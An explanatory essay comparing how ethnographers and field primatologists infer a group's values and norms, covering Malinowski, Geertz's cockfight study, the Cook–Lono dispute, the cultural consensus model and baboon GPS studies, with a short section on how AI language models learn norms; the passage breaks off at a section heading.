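# What ethnography and field primatology teach about learning another group's values without harm

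## How do outsiders study a group whose values they do not share?

Ethnography is the study of a community by living in it for a long time, and the word also covers the written account that results. Field primatology is the study of monkeys, apes and lemurs where they live. Ethnographers work among people whose idea of a good life may differ from their own, and primatologists work among animals that cannot answer questions. Both have to infer what a group cares about from its behaviour, while the group is also reacting to their presence. Developers of AI systems face a version of this problem, because their systems learn people's expectations of one another's behaviour from what people write, choose and do.

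Behaviour alone can mislead an observer about what people value. In the *kula*, a system of exchange among the islands off eastern New Guinea, men sail long distances to trade shell armbands and necklaces with partners, and later pass on what they have received. A visitor who watched a man give away a fine armband might wrongly conclude that he cared little for it. The Polish anthropologist Malinowski wrote in *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922) that such a man values these possessions most of all, even though he cannot stay attached to them. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's entry on values summarises Nancy Munn's later research on the island of Gawa. She found that people there wanted above all to spread their fame between islands and did so by attaching their names to prestigious shells, which would make the gift evidence of how much the shell matters.

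### Values, norms, preferences and sanctions

A *value* is whatever members of a group treat as worth pursuing or protecting, whether or not they say so. A *norm* is a standard of behaviour that members expect of each other and enforce. A *sanction* is a response that punishes or excludes someone who breaks a norm, and can range from silence to violence. A *preference* is what an individual picks when several options are open, regardless of others' approval. Suppose a villager would rather sleep than go to a neighbour's funeral, but goes because people stop talking for a month to anyone who stays away. The preference, norm and sanction are fairly plain, but the value behind the norm could be respect for the dead, loyalty among neighbours or safety from ghosts, and the villager's attendance fits each equally well.

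Anthropologists disagree about what a value is. Clyde Kluckhohn's influential 1951 definition tied values to the desirable, which The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology glosses as desires that people consider justified. Kluckhohn also designed a large Harvard project, which ran from 1949 to 1955, to compare the values of five communities in western New Mexico (Navaho, Zuni, Spanish-American, Mormon and Texan). The researchers described each community in some detail but never found a way to compare the value systems, and anthropologists commonly remember the project as a failure. Among later theorists, Louis Dumont placed values in the structure of a culture, where they exist independently of any one person, while David Graeber saw them in action and proposed to gauge how much something matters to people by the share of their creative energy they put into it.

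The word is even more contested for primates. If a value is a desire that its holder considers justified, then a chimpanzee that chooses figs over leaves has shown only a preference, since nobody can ask it whether the choice was a good one. Graeber's yardstick is also hard to apply. Researchers can time how animals spend their day, but Graeber was talking about how people represent the importance of their actions to themselves, which a time budget doesn't measure. A definition based on what a group *treats* as worth protecting can include animals, but it leaves open how much thought lies behind the treatment.

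### Fieldwork among people

Many nineteenth-century anthropologists stayed at home. James Frazer, who wrote *The Golden Bough*, sent questionnaires to missionaries and colonists and drew sweeping conclusions about human belief from their answers. *Doing Fieldwork*, by Martínez, Brellas and Nelson, points out that such reports could be wrong because new converts would probably leave out practices their missionary disliked, and people paid by an official for stories might make some up.

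Malinowski usually gets the credit for replacing this with residence, and Hann and James, in *Argonauts Revisited*, note that his book still has a wide reputation as the groundwork of modern ethnographic method. He was not the first to move in. In 1908 W. H. R. Rivers and Arthur Hocart lived for almost four months on the small island of Simbo in the Solomons, as Hviding and Berg, in *The Ethnographic Experiment in Island Melanesia*, recount. The University of Cambridge credits that expedition with pioneering *participant observation*, which means learning a way of life by taking part in it while recording it. Malinowski stayed longer and explained at length how he went about it. By his own dated list, the two expeditions on which he worked in the Trobriand Islands lasted about a year each, from May 1915 to May 1916 and from October 1917 to October 1918. (The "nearly four years" that Martínez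 and colleagues give can only be right if it includes long absences.)

Malinowski's fieldwork began badly on the south coast of New Guinea. He exchanged compliments in pidgin English, handed round tobacco, asked the names of tools, took a village census and drew up genealogies. He called the result "dead material" because he could not get people's own interpretations of any of it. The white residents had been there for years but, in his judgement, knew hardly anything about the local people really well. It helped to camp inside a village, far enough from other Europeans that he had to seek out the villagers when he wanted company. In Omarakana, his Trobriand base, people who saw him every day stopped being curious or alarmed, and came to put up with him as a nuisance who gave out tobacco. That is his own impression; he did not measure it. He also kept breaching etiquette, and the villagers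 told him so. Such corrections are about as direct as evidence of a norm gets, because the observer has broken the norm and somebody has enforced it on him.

In a 1951 passage reprinted in UEFAP's *The Rules of Good Fieldwork*, the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard argued that fieldworkers should learn the local language before anything else and do without interpreters from the start. He thought the hardest job in fieldwork was to establish what a few key words mean, which anthropologists can do only by learning to use them correctly in conversation. He also liked that anthropologists who do not know the language arrive "as pupil, not as master". Malinowski, a generation earlier, at first translated statements as he took them down, but found that they lost their point and ended up writing his notes entirely in Kiriwinian, the local language.

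Evans-Pritchard allowed one to three years to study a single people, enough to see every season and to test conclusions as they formed. Howell (2018), in *Ethnography*, adds that what people say they do often differs greatly from what they do, and that only long fieldwork reveals the difference. An ethnographer who left after two weeks of interviews would know which norms people profess, but not how closely they follow them.

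Ethnographers also interview *informants*, members of the community who explain its practices to them. The encyclopedia article *Research, Ethnographic* gives five to twenty informants as a typical number, each interviewed repeatedly over months or even years. Malinowski found it useless to ask informants for general rules with questions like "How do you treat and punish a criminal?" Discussing a real case made people argue, take sides and express indignation, and he could then lead them on to other cases until he had enough to work out the rule himself.

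Oxford University Press' *Ethnography* distinguishes jot notes, scribbled in a small notebook, from the full field notes that the ethnographer writes up afterwards and the "headnotes" that stay in memory. Malinowski advised keeping a diary from the earliest days, because small peculiarities stop standing out once they are familiar, and recording deviations alongside what was normal. He drafted an outline of the kula at least half a dozen times in the field and between expeditions, and each draft exposed questions he had not known to ask. He wanted readers of the finished book to be able to separate what he had seen and been told from what he had concluded, so he included a dated table of the events he witnessed. Later ethnographers added the ideal of *thick description*, an account of an act that includes what it means to those involved.

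### Fieldwork among primates

Primatologists go through similar stages, but without conversation. *Habituating primates*, a practical guide by Williamson and Feistner (2011), begins with the zoo, where a student can learn a species' postures and alarm calls and practise telling individuals apart. In the forest, the observer listens for calls or falling fruit, looks for nests and dung, or waits near a sleeping site before dawn.

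The next step is *habituation*, repeated neutral exposure to people until the animals stop fleeing from or threatening them. The same one or two people should go each time, in the same clothes, and stay visible but beyond the distance that causes alarm. They sit or crouch, avoid sudden gestures, never hide or creep up, and often make an identifying noise (with gorillas, a belch or a clack of the tongue). In the early months they give up most observation so that the animals can see them. Williamson and Feistner suggest scoring each reaction as flight, avoidance, curiosity, display or ignoring. They estimate that habituating animals that nobody has hunted or fed takes roughly under an hour for bushbabies, a month for orangutans, and five to fifteen years for chimpanzees and lowland gorillas.

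Alcayna-Stevens (2016), in *Habituating field scientists*, describes how bonobos get used to researchers at Luikotale, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where she worked as a research assistant. At first the bonobos call out in alarm, drop to the ground and run. Researchers may then search for days to get another five minutes with them. After several months the alarm calls fade, and eventually people can walk five to seven metres behind them. Work on the first community there began in 2003, and by 2007 the assistants could collect data daily. Alcayna-Stevens is sceptical of the usual aim of making the observer a neutral element of the environment, because she argues that things take on more meaning as they grow familiar.

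Few teams used to measure habituation, the process by which wild animals get used to observers. Hernández Tienda, Majolo and colleagues (2022) measured it in *The Habituation Process in Two Groups of Wild Moor Macaques (Macaca maura)*, which covers groups of 56 and 41 monkeys on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. Over seven months, with about 120 days per group and more than 7,800 encounters, neutral responses became more common, fearful ones became rarer, and the monkeys let people come closer. Contrary to the team's predictions, the time needed to find a group did not fall, and the monkeys reacted more calmly when more than one researcher was present. The team considered a group habituated when researchers could come within 25 metres of its centre and record individuals reliably. Other sites use the term differently, but it always describes the absence of a visible reaction. Habituated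 animals may still behave differently than they would with nobody there, and the process also harms them in some ways, including through disease.

Giving wild animals food to draw them into close view, known as *provisioning*, speeds up research but also alters natural behaviour. Williamson and Feistner, in the 2003 edition of their guide, trace the practice to the macaques of Koshima in Japan about fifty years earlier. Japanese primatologists of that period, whose leading figure was Kinji Imanishi of Kyoto University, also named every monkey and followed the same families for decades, when many Western scientists still thought names unscientific. This approach proved more durable than provisioning. Elsewhere researchers learn to recognise animals by the shape of a face, a notched ear or a missing finger. Anyone studying social rules needs to recognise individuals, because a slap from a mother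 and a slap from a rival look alike until the observer knows who the animals are and what has happened between them.

Once observers can see and recognise the animals, they must decide what to write down. Altmann (1974), in *Observational Study of Behavior*, called the common practice of recording as much as possible of whatever is easiest to see *ad libitum sampling*. She objected that nobody can later separate real differences between animals from differences in what caught the observer's eye. If such notes contain more male aggression than female, males may be more aggressive, or their fights may be easier to notice. She and Stuart Altmann had suspected a similar flaw in their own baboon data, which had a midday peak in social behaviour, because the observers were more likely to take a break at midday if nothing special was happening.

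The remedy most associated with her paper is *focal-animal sampling*. The observer picks an individual by a rule fixed in advance, such as a random draw or a rota, follows it for a set period, and records every occurrence of the specified behaviours, dramatic or dull. The observer also records how long the period lasted and how long the animal was in view. Dividing the counts by the time in view gives rates. Suppose a male threatens others twelve times in six hours of visibility, and a female eight times in two hours. The raw counts make him look more aggressive, but her rate is four threats an hour and his is two.

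The method can still miss hidden behaviour. Altmann noted that a subordinate male might tend to mate out of sight of the others, and so out of the observer's sight, even if he is visible for as much of the day as the dominant male. This is a problem for studying norms, because individuals have the most reason to hide behaviour that others would punish.

Malinowski and Altmann seem to disagree about how to treat striking events. He told fieldworkers to investigate a quarrel as soon as it broke out, while people were too excited to be reticent, whereas she regarded attention to such events as a source of bias. But he also insisted on covering the ordinary as thoroughly as the astonishing, and she accepted that unsystematic notes record rare and significant events. They probably differ because Malinowski could ask the people in a quarrel what it was about, which Altmann could not do with primates.

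### How AI systems take in norms

A large language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and in the process absorbs how people describe, praise and condemn conduct. Developers then usually train it to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of good answers or completed tasks. They also collect ratings by asking people to pick the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict these choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers write down principles and have a model judge or revise answers according to them. Systems can also learn through use, because people correct them while working with them, some systems store notes on a user's habits, and companies can feed conversations back into training. A system trained only on text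 is roughly in Frazer's position, with other people's reports and no way to check them. Ratings and use bring it nearer to the people concerned, although the raters are often hired workers who may not belong to the community whose norms are in question.

Ethnographers, field primatologists and AI systems all get a partial sample, filtered by an informant's discretion, thick foliage or the habits of people who write online. They have to infer from it what a group cares about, and several answers usually fit the same evidence. All three also become part of the life of the group they learn about. The villagers had to live with Malinowski, the macaques had to live with five researchers working in shifts, and people who use a chatbot every day may come to write or decide differently because of it. The learners differ most in who can correct them. Trobrianders could tell Malinowski that he had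 behaved badly and could, in principle, tell him that he had misunderstood. A macaque can threaten an observer but cannot dispute her interpretation. An AI system receives many corrections, but most come from individuals and concern a particular answer, and a community as a whole rarely gets to see what the system has concluded about it.

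## How can an outsider tell what a practice means to the people who follow it?

An observer of an unfamiliar practice sees movements, objects and perhaps money changing hands, and has to work out what the people involved think they are doing. Some anthropologists treat this much like reading a difficult text. Others ask many informants the same questions and calculate which answers they share. Both approaches depend on assumptions about how reasonable and how united the people under study are.

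### Winks and twitches

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys who each contract the right eyelid. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. The winker is deliberately sending his friend a specific message in a code they both know, while hiding it from everyone else. Ryle then added a boy who parodies the wink to amuse his friends, and who might rehearse the parody alone in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement in every case. Ryle called an account of the movement alone a *thin description*, and an account that also identifies it as a wink, a parody or a rehearsal a *thick* one.

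Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, used Ryle's term "thick description" to define ethnography. His own example was a story from 1912 that an informant in Morocco told him in 1968. Raiders had robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under the local trade pacts Cohen could claim four or five times the value of his goods, so he went out with an allied sheikh and a few armed men and seized the flock of the raiders' tribe. The two sides settled on five hundred sheep, which Cohen drove home. The French, who had abolished the pacts, took him for a spy working with rebels, jailed him and confiscated the sheep.

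A visitor who recorded only who drove whose sheep where could get every detail right and still not know whether this was theft, compensation or rebellion. Geertz thought it was different things to the Jewish, Berber and French participants, and that an ethnographer had to explain how their readings collided. He also admitted that ethnographers have no direct access to any of these readings. Their data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions". This makes Malinowski's line between evidence and conclusion hard to draw, since the informant's own conclusions were already part of what Geertz wrote down. (The term has since reached AI research, where Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, argues for "thick alignment" and Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, propose using language models to produce thick descriptions in bulk.)

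### Betting on a relative's rooster

Geertz's best-known attempt at thick description, *Deep Play* (1972), is about gambling on cockfights in Bali. He writes that he and his wife moved into a village of about five hundred people in 1958, and that the villagers ignored them until police raided an illegal cockfight and the couple ran away with everyone else. He then spent about as much time studying cockfights as he did witchcraft, irrigation, caste or marriage.

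Each cockfight involves two kinds of bet. The owners of the two birds, with their allies, make a large bet in the centre of the ring, always at even money. Spectators then make smaller bets with each other at odds from 10–9 to 2–1. In the 57 matches for which Geertz had reliable figures, the centre bet ranged from 15 to 500 ringgits and averaged 85, at a time when a manual labourer earned about 3 ringgits a day.

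The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had a name, "deep play", for gambling at stakes so high that it makes no sense to take part. If someone with a thousand pounds bets five hundred of it on a fair coin, the loss would hurt more than the win would help, and the same goes for the opponent. Bentham concluded that the law should prevent such bets. Geertz's answer was that a Balinese man in a big fight is mainly staking his standing among people who matter to him, and that the size of the bet is what makes the contest serious. (Nobody's rank actually changes. The winner affirms his for a moment, and the loser puts up with an insult.)

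The evidence for this comes mostly from which roosters men bet on. A man almost never bets against a rooster that belongs to his own kin group. If he is sure it will lose, he may not bet at all, but in a deep fight he nearly always feels he has to back it. When no relative is involved, he supports an allied group's bird, and when the opponent comes from another village, he supports the local one. A man with relatives or allies on both sides tends to avoid betting by going for a cup of coffee. Two men who have formally broken off relations bet very heavily against each other, and one of them can signal a reconciliation by backing the other's bird. People remember for years whose fine rooster they beat, but rarely how much they won.

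The kinship pattern is better evidence than Geertz's statistics, because a man who wanted only money would bet against his cousin's weak rooster if the odds were good. In fights with centre bets below 40 ringgits, the favourite won 19 times out of 29, while in fights above 100 ringgits, favourites and underdogs won seven each. This fits Geertz's claim that people match the birds more carefully when the stakes are high, but as he points out, gamblers who cared only about money would do that too. By his own calculation, chance alone would also produce a result like the one in the small fights about five times in a hundred. Regulars at large fights roughly break even over time, so the betting costs them less than Bentham's calculation suggests. The men who do ruin themselves are mostly addicts who play the smaller fights for money, and serious cockfighters look down on them.

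### Emic and etic accounts

An *emic* account describes a practice in the group's own categories, and an *etic* account describes it in the observer's. The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined the words in the 1950s from "phonemic" and "phonetic". A phonetic transcription records differences in sound whether or not they matter to speakers, while a phonemic one records only those that can change one word into another. English speakers add a puff of air to the *p* in "pin" but not in "spin", and hardly anyone notices. In Hindi, the same puff of air distinguishes *phal* (fruit) from *pal* (moment).

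An etic account of the Balinese cockfight uses an observer's categories, such as stakes measured in days of wages, win rates, degrees of kinship and Bentham's idea of deep play. An emic account uses the participants' own categories, such as the distinction between a true cockfighter and a *potét*, a driven gambler, a word that also means thief or reprobate. It would also include the Balinese word for betting against one's own side, *mpura*, which is the word for "pardon me". The word reveals a norm against such bets that an observer could easily miss in a ledger, where a disloyal bet looks like any other. But the ledger could show that people commit this offence far more often than they admit.

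Etic and emic claims need different tests. Other observers can check an etic claim by applying the same categories to the same events. An emic claim is right only if members of the group draw the distinction themselves, so someone has to ask them or observe them drawing it. Geertz warned against mistaking emic analysis for mind reading. When an ethnographer writes about Berber ideas of honour, she uses the categories she imagines Berbers use, and her description could be wrong like any other hypothesis.

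### The principle of charity

An outsider who misinterprets a practice may struggle to discover the mistake. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine considered an extreme case he called *radical translation*, in which a linguist arrives among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine argued that several incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers ever say and do. His practical advice, known as the *principle of charity*, was that a translation is probably wrong if it makes people assert something obviously silly.

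In the 1970s another American philosopher, Donald Davidson, turned this advice into a requirement. In what he called *radical interpretation*, the interpreter can tell which sentences a speaker accepts as true, but at first knows neither what the sentences mean nor what the speaker believes. Which sentences the speaker accepts depends on both, so the interpreter would need to know one to work out the other. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is reasonably consistent and right about most things, especially those in plain view. The interpreter can drop this assumption in particular cases, but if she dropped it altogether she could never show that a translation was wrong, because a strange belief could explain any mismatch.

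Actions raise the same difficulty, with desires in place of meanings. Suppose a Balinese man bets ten ringgits on his cousin's rooster, which looks like the weaker bird. He may want money and believe the rooster will win. He may believe it will lose and want his cousin to see him backing it. An observer could even suppose that he wants to be poor and believes it will lose. Each combination predicts the same bet, so the observer has to work out beliefs and desires together. Watching more bets helps. If he backs his cousin's birds at any odds but picks strangers' birds carefully, loyalty looks like the better explanation. But this reasoning assumes that he wants roughly the same things from week to week and does what he thinks will get them.

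Philosophers disagree about how much more to assume. In a strong version of charity, the interpreter assumes that other people mostly share her beliefs. In a weaker version, often called the principle of humanity, she assumes that they believe what she would have believed with their upbringing and evidence. The weaker version allows for beliefs she finds bizarre, as long as she can see how someone might come to hold them.

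### Did the Hawaiians take Captain Cook for a god?

A long quarrel between two anthropologists, Marshall Sahlins and Gananath Obeyesekere, shows why the choice matters. The British explorer James Cook returned to the Hawaiian islands in November 1778, during a ceremonial season called the Makahiki. According to The New York Review of Books, the festival lasted four months and celebrated the yearly rebirth of nature. Its central event was the arrival of the god Lono. People carried his image, made of bark cloth and birdskin, clockwise around the island for a month. Cook landed in January 1779. Priests took him through ceremonies at a temple, and people called him Lono. He left in early February, but a damaged mast forced him back about a week later, and Hawaiians killed him on the shore on 14 February.

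Sahlins's best argument is that one hypothesis explains both Cook's welcome and his killing. Cook arrived in Lono's season and sailed around the island in the direction Lono travels, and priests received him with rites that suited Lono. He also left at about the time Lono was due to leave. When he came back, the season was over and he was, as Times Higher Education puts it, "out of phase with the local ritual cycle". Lono was supposed to be gone and the king back in charge, so Cook's return looked like a challenge to the king. Without some explanation of this kind, the Hawaiians seem to have had little reason to turn on an honoured guest within days, although there were also thefts and a botched attempt to take the king hostage.

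Obeyesekere's reply, *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992), makes two main arguments, according to a review of Sahlins's later book *How "Natives" Think*. The first is that Europeans were very ready to believe that "natives" would take a European for a god, and so read deification into what Cook's crew had written. The second is that the surviving evidence fits a less exotic account, in which the Hawaiians gave a powerful visitor the name of a god and the rank of a high chief. Obeyesekere credits the Hawaiians with the practical good sense that people everywhere have, which let them see that Cook's ships looked nothing like a god's canoe and that his crew behaved like ordinary sailors. His best argument is that agreement between the journals and the Hawaiian histories proves less than it seems to if the journals were written by men who expected to be worshipped and the histories were written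 decades later by educated Hawaiians in a Christian society.

Sahlins had already faced a version of the second point in *Captain Cook at Hawaii* (1989), where he answered three critics from Copenhagen. They argued that the events of the voyage could not have matched the Makahiki rites, because the rites did not exist in that form at the time. He replied to Obeyesekere in *How 'Natives' Think* (1995), which Kirkus Reviews called "openly hostile". In it he rejects the idea that a universal practical rationality would have kept Hawaiians from seeing Cook as Lono. He argues that Obeyesekere defends the Hawaiians by making them think like modern Europeans.

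Obeyesekere uses something close to the strong version of charity. Its main risk, as Sahlins rightly says, is that interpreters find their own common sense wherever they look. The risk in Sahlins's approach is that almost any odd report becomes believable once somebody has supplied a culture to fit it, including reports that flattered the people who wrote them. Part of the dispute is about the Hawaiian word *akua*, usually translated as "god". If an *akua* can appear in human form, "Cook was Lono" is a much smaller claim than it sounds to someone brought up on the Christian God, and closer to "Cook was a great chief called Lono". Interpreters have to work out both what the word meant and what people believed from the same few weeks of behaviour. This is Davidson's problem, but here the speakers are no longer around to answer questions.

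In *Different cultures, different rationalities?*, Steven Lukes compares the dispute between Sahlins and Obeyesekere with an older one, in which the philosopher Peter Winch criticised Evans-Pritchard's study of witchcraft among the Azande of central Africa for judging their beliefs by outside standards of what is rational and real. Lukes prefers Sahlins's way of interpreting the Hawaiians to Obeyesekere's, which he calls "Davidsonian", but rejects Sahlins's claim that different cultures have different rationalities. Lukes seems right, because on Sahlins's own account the Hawaiians noticed a coincidence of timing, direction and appearance and drew a conclusion from it, which is ordinary reasoning from premises that Europeans did not share. Obeyesekere's doubts about the sources still stand, but they are a reason to be less certain about what the Hawaiians thought, not evidence that they thought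 something else.

### Working out who knows the rules

An ethnographer with living informants can at least ask them what a practice means, but they often contradict each other, and she may not be able to tell who is right. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a method for estimating both the right answers and how well each informant knows them, using only the informants' answers.

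Suppose she asks everyone the same yes/no questions about what the village expects, such as whether a man must go to the funeral of his wife's uncle. Informant *i* knows the answer to any given question with probability D*i*, which Romney and colleagues call *cultural competence*, and otherwise guesses, with an even chance of either answer. Informants *i* and *j* can then give the same answer in several ways:

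- Both know it, with probability D*i*D*j*.
- One knows it and the other guesses right, with probability D*i*(1 − D*j*)/2 + D*j*(1 − D*i*)/2.
- Neither knows it and they happen to guess alike, with probability (1 − D*i*)(1 − D*j*)/2.

The probability that two informants agree is therefore (1 + D*i*D*j*)/2, where D*i* and D*j* are their competences. It ranges from one half for two people who know nothing to 1 for two who know everything. The product D*i*D*j* is then twice the agreement rate minus 1. One pair of informants gives only the product of their competences, but three informants form three pairs, which is enough to find each person's competence.

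Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each answer 200 questions. Ana and Ben agree on 172 of them (0.86), Ana and Cleo on 145 (0.725), and Ben and Cleo on 140 (0.70). The products of their competences are therefore 0.72 for Ana and Ben, 0.45 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.40 for Ben and Cleo. Multiplying the two products that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence: 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81. Ana's competence is therefore 0.9, which makes Ben's 0.8 and Cleo's 0.5, and the ethnographer can calculate all three without knowing the correct answer to any question.

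Ana is right with probability 0.95, counting lucky guesses, and wrong with probability 0.05, so a "yes" from her multiplies the odds of "yes" by 19. For a person with competence D, the multiplier is (1 + D)/(1 − D), which gives 9 for Ben and 3 for Cleo. If the three answer independently, the ethnographer can combine their answers by multiplying these numbers or adding their logarithms. Each answer's weight in the model is therefore ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)), which is 2.94 for Ana, 2.20 for Ben and 1.10 for Cleo. When Ana says yes and the other two say no, "no" wins by 3.30 to 2.94. The odds are only 27 to 19, or a probability of about 59%, so the ethnographer has good reason to ask someone else. If Cleo's competence had been only 0.3, Ana's answer would have outweighed the other two.

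With more than three informants there are more pairs than unknowns, and a computer finds the competences that fit best. Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who took a 40-question true/false quiz. The competences estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' scores, and the method recovered every answer but one. On that question, most of the students wrongly thought that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus. Even with only four students, two of them rather bad at the quiz, the method recovered 37 answers. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95% of questions at 99% confidence.

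The Spartacus mistake matters less for norms than for trivia. Most students can be wrong about a film star, but if nearly everyone in a village expects a man to attend the funeral, that expectation is the norm the ethnographer is looking for. The model does, however, depend on informants answering independently, so informants who had agreed on a story to mislead the visitor would look highly competent.

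Its most important assumption is that one set of answers applies to everybody. Romney and colleagues check this with factor analysis, which looks for underlying quantities that would explain the pattern of agreement. If competence is the only such quantity, the first factor should be several times larger than the second, and nobody should score negatively on it. They tested two beliefs about illness in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, and average competence was 0.82. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they need hot or cold medicine, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores. People in this town, at least, did not share one set of hot–cold beliefs, though many writers had taken the system to be shared across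 Latin America.

The check works less well when factions differ on only a few points. Suppose seven informants in a village belong to one faction and three to another, everyone knows their own faction's rules perfectly, and the factions disagree about one question in five. The first factor would still be more than five times as large as the second, about the same ratio as in the students' quiz, and no one would have a negative score. The ethnographer would probably conclude that the village has one set of rules. She would report the majority's rules as everyone's and give the three dissenters a competence of a little over 0.7, as if they simply knew the rules less well.

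### Can anyone check an interpretation?

Romney and colleagues hoped to make anthropologists' confidence in their conclusions more objective. Thirteen years earlier, Geertz had attacked the tradition behind their model. That tradition followed the anthropologist Ward Goodenough in treating culture as what people need to know to behave acceptably. Geertz thought this confused a practice with the knowledge needed to perform it. He argued that knowing how to wink isn't winking, and that nobody would identify a Beethoven quartet with the skills needed to play it. A consensus analysis could probably confirm that Balinese men agree that one should not bet against a cousin's rooster, but it could not show why such a bet is an insult. Somebody would also first have to know Bali well enough to think of asking about such bets.

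Critics of Geertz make the opposite complaint, that readers cannot tell whether his interpretations are right. In his cockfight essay, most of the evidence for the link between betting and kinship is a list of seventeen points that he says he will "simply pronounce to be facts", assuring readers that he has examples, statements and numbers to back them up. *Deeper Play* (2015), an article about a Balinese temple ritual, argues that the essay contains very little description after the first few pages. In a footnote, Geertz discusses the killings of December 1965, when between forty and eighty thousand Balinese died in two weeks, largely at the hands of other Balinese. He denies that anyone could have predicted the killings from the cockfight, but thinks they seem less contrary to Balinese character to someone who has understood it. A critic might fairly ask what the Balinese could have done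 that would have counted against his interpretation.

Interpretivists reply that an outsider has no uninterpreted facts to check a reading against, since even "he winked" is an interpretation. Geertz preferred "appraisal" to "verification", and judged an account by whether it separates winks from twitches and makes puzzling behaviour less puzzling. He didn't think coherence was enough, because nothing is "so coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story". An interpretation has to stay close to what particular people said and did, and other anthropologists can reject it by offering a better one.

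This is a good answer to anyone who wants ethnography to work like physics, but it doesn't excuse withholding the numbers. Another ethnographer could test the claim that men back their relatives' birds, and do so more reliably as the stakes rise, by sitting at the ringside and counting. If men turned out to bet freely against their brothers in the biggest fights, that would be strong evidence against Geertz's account of status. The Balinese could also contradict him, though he reports that they say much the same thing about village rivalries. His larger claim, that the cockfight is a story the Balinese tell themselves about themselves, is much harder to test. It is also unclear which Balinese he means, since he reports that the women do not watch.

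## Can norms be read in animals that cannot be interviewed?

Primatologists have no informants to correct them, so they need other ways to tell whether a pattern of behaviour is a norm. Researchers have tracked a troop by satellite, played staged quarrels to wild monkeys, shown films of killings to apes in zoos, and given monkeys unequal rewards for the same task.

### Regularity, expectation and enforcement

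Suppose low-ranking monkeys in a troop never take food from high-ranking ones. An observer who calls this a rule could mean that the monkeys regularly behave this way, that they expect one another to, or that they enforce it. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need quite different evidence.

Regular behaviour alone is poor evidence of a norm. If low-ranking monkeys all behave the same way, each may simply have learned that stronger animals bite. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a sceptical review, gives this example and attributes the pattern to individual learning and fear of retaliation.

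Expectation is better evidence, but the word has two meanings. A woman may expect her neighbour to leave for work at eight and not to open her letters. She is surprised if he leaves at nine, but indignant if he opens her letters. Only the expectation about the letters involves a norm. Experiments can often detect surprise in animals, but indignation is much harder to identify.

Enforcement is the most informative of the three, provided that the enforcer has nothing to gain. A monkey that bites a thief may only be defending its food. Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues (2015), in *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, therefore argue that researchers should look for reactions from uninvolved bystanders. Even these reactions may reflect different kinds of norm. In a *quasi social norm*, a cue such as a scream triggers the reaction automatically. In a *proto social norm*,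 the bystander reacts to the event itself, such as an adult harming an infant. A *collective social norm* also requires the animal to know that the rest of the group shares its expectation, which the team thinks is probably unique to humans.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes sets a less demanding standard for what counts as a norm. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, divide her account of norms into compliance (acting in ways that win approval), enforcement (reacting well or badly to what others do) and commentary (judging conduct in words). Animals have no commentary, but in her reply, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes says that compliance and enforcement are enough for an implicit norm, and that the enforcers need not intend to teach anything. On this view, a fieldworker could find a norm among monkeys without settling what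 the monkeys think about it.

### Whom do baboons follow?

A baboon troop travels together, so when its members want to go different ways, they have to resolve the disagreement. In July 2012 researchers in central Kenya set out to see how. According to *Individual variation in local interaction rules can explain emergent patterns*, the team trapped 33 of the 46 members of a troop of olive baboons in cages baited with maize, sedated those that were big enough, and fitted 26 with GPS collars. One collar failed almost at once. The other 25 recorded each animal's position once a second for 14 days, which gave 20 million data points, according to the University of Oxford's *Baboon troop movements are 'democratic'*.

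For their 2015 paper, Ariana Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues searched these tracks for moments when one baboon moved away from another. Sometimes the first "pulled" the other along, and sometimes the other stayed "anchored" and the first gave up. Females pulled others as successfully as males, and dominant animals had no advantage. Baboons were more likely to follow when several others set off in the same direction. If the others set off in slightly different directions, followers took a middle course, and if the directions differed a lot, followers went with the larger party.

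In a human assembly, majority rule is a norm, and people who ignore the vote can expect complaints. The collar data contain nothing comparable. A baboon that goes its own way may not be breaking a rule, only increasing its risk of meeting a leopard alone. *Compromise or choose*, a study of two groups of vulturine guineafowl, reports that the birds also compromise when their differences are small and follow the majority when they are large, and proposes that a common process governs such decisions across species. If so, the process probably doesn't require much thought about what others ought to do.

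The 2015 analysis also left out the landscape. In *Habitat and social factors shape individual decisions and emergent group structure*, Strandburg-Peshkin, Farine and colleagues (2017) built a three-dimensional model of the area from drone photographs and used it to predict each baboon's next five-metre step. The best predictor was how many other baboons had passed through a spot in the previous four and a half minutes. The next best was the direction of the sleeping site, which the baboons left in the morning and returned to in the evening. The baboons also tended to stay on a road once they were on it. Two baboons on the same road may therefore look like a leader and a follower when both are there because the road is easier to walk on.

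Researchers have also found order in the lines baboons form when they travel. *Baboon travel progressions as a “social spandrel” in collective animal behaviour* covers 78 of these processions over 36 days in South Africa. A spandrel in biology is a by-product, and the proposed explanation is that the order results from who is close to whom and serves no purpose itself. An observer who saw the same animals in the same places each day could easily mistake this order for a rule of precedence.

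GPS collars solve one of the problems Altmann identified, since they record dull movements as reliably as dramatic ones. But they don't record threats, so they can't show whether baboons mind when one of them strays.

### Staged quarrels

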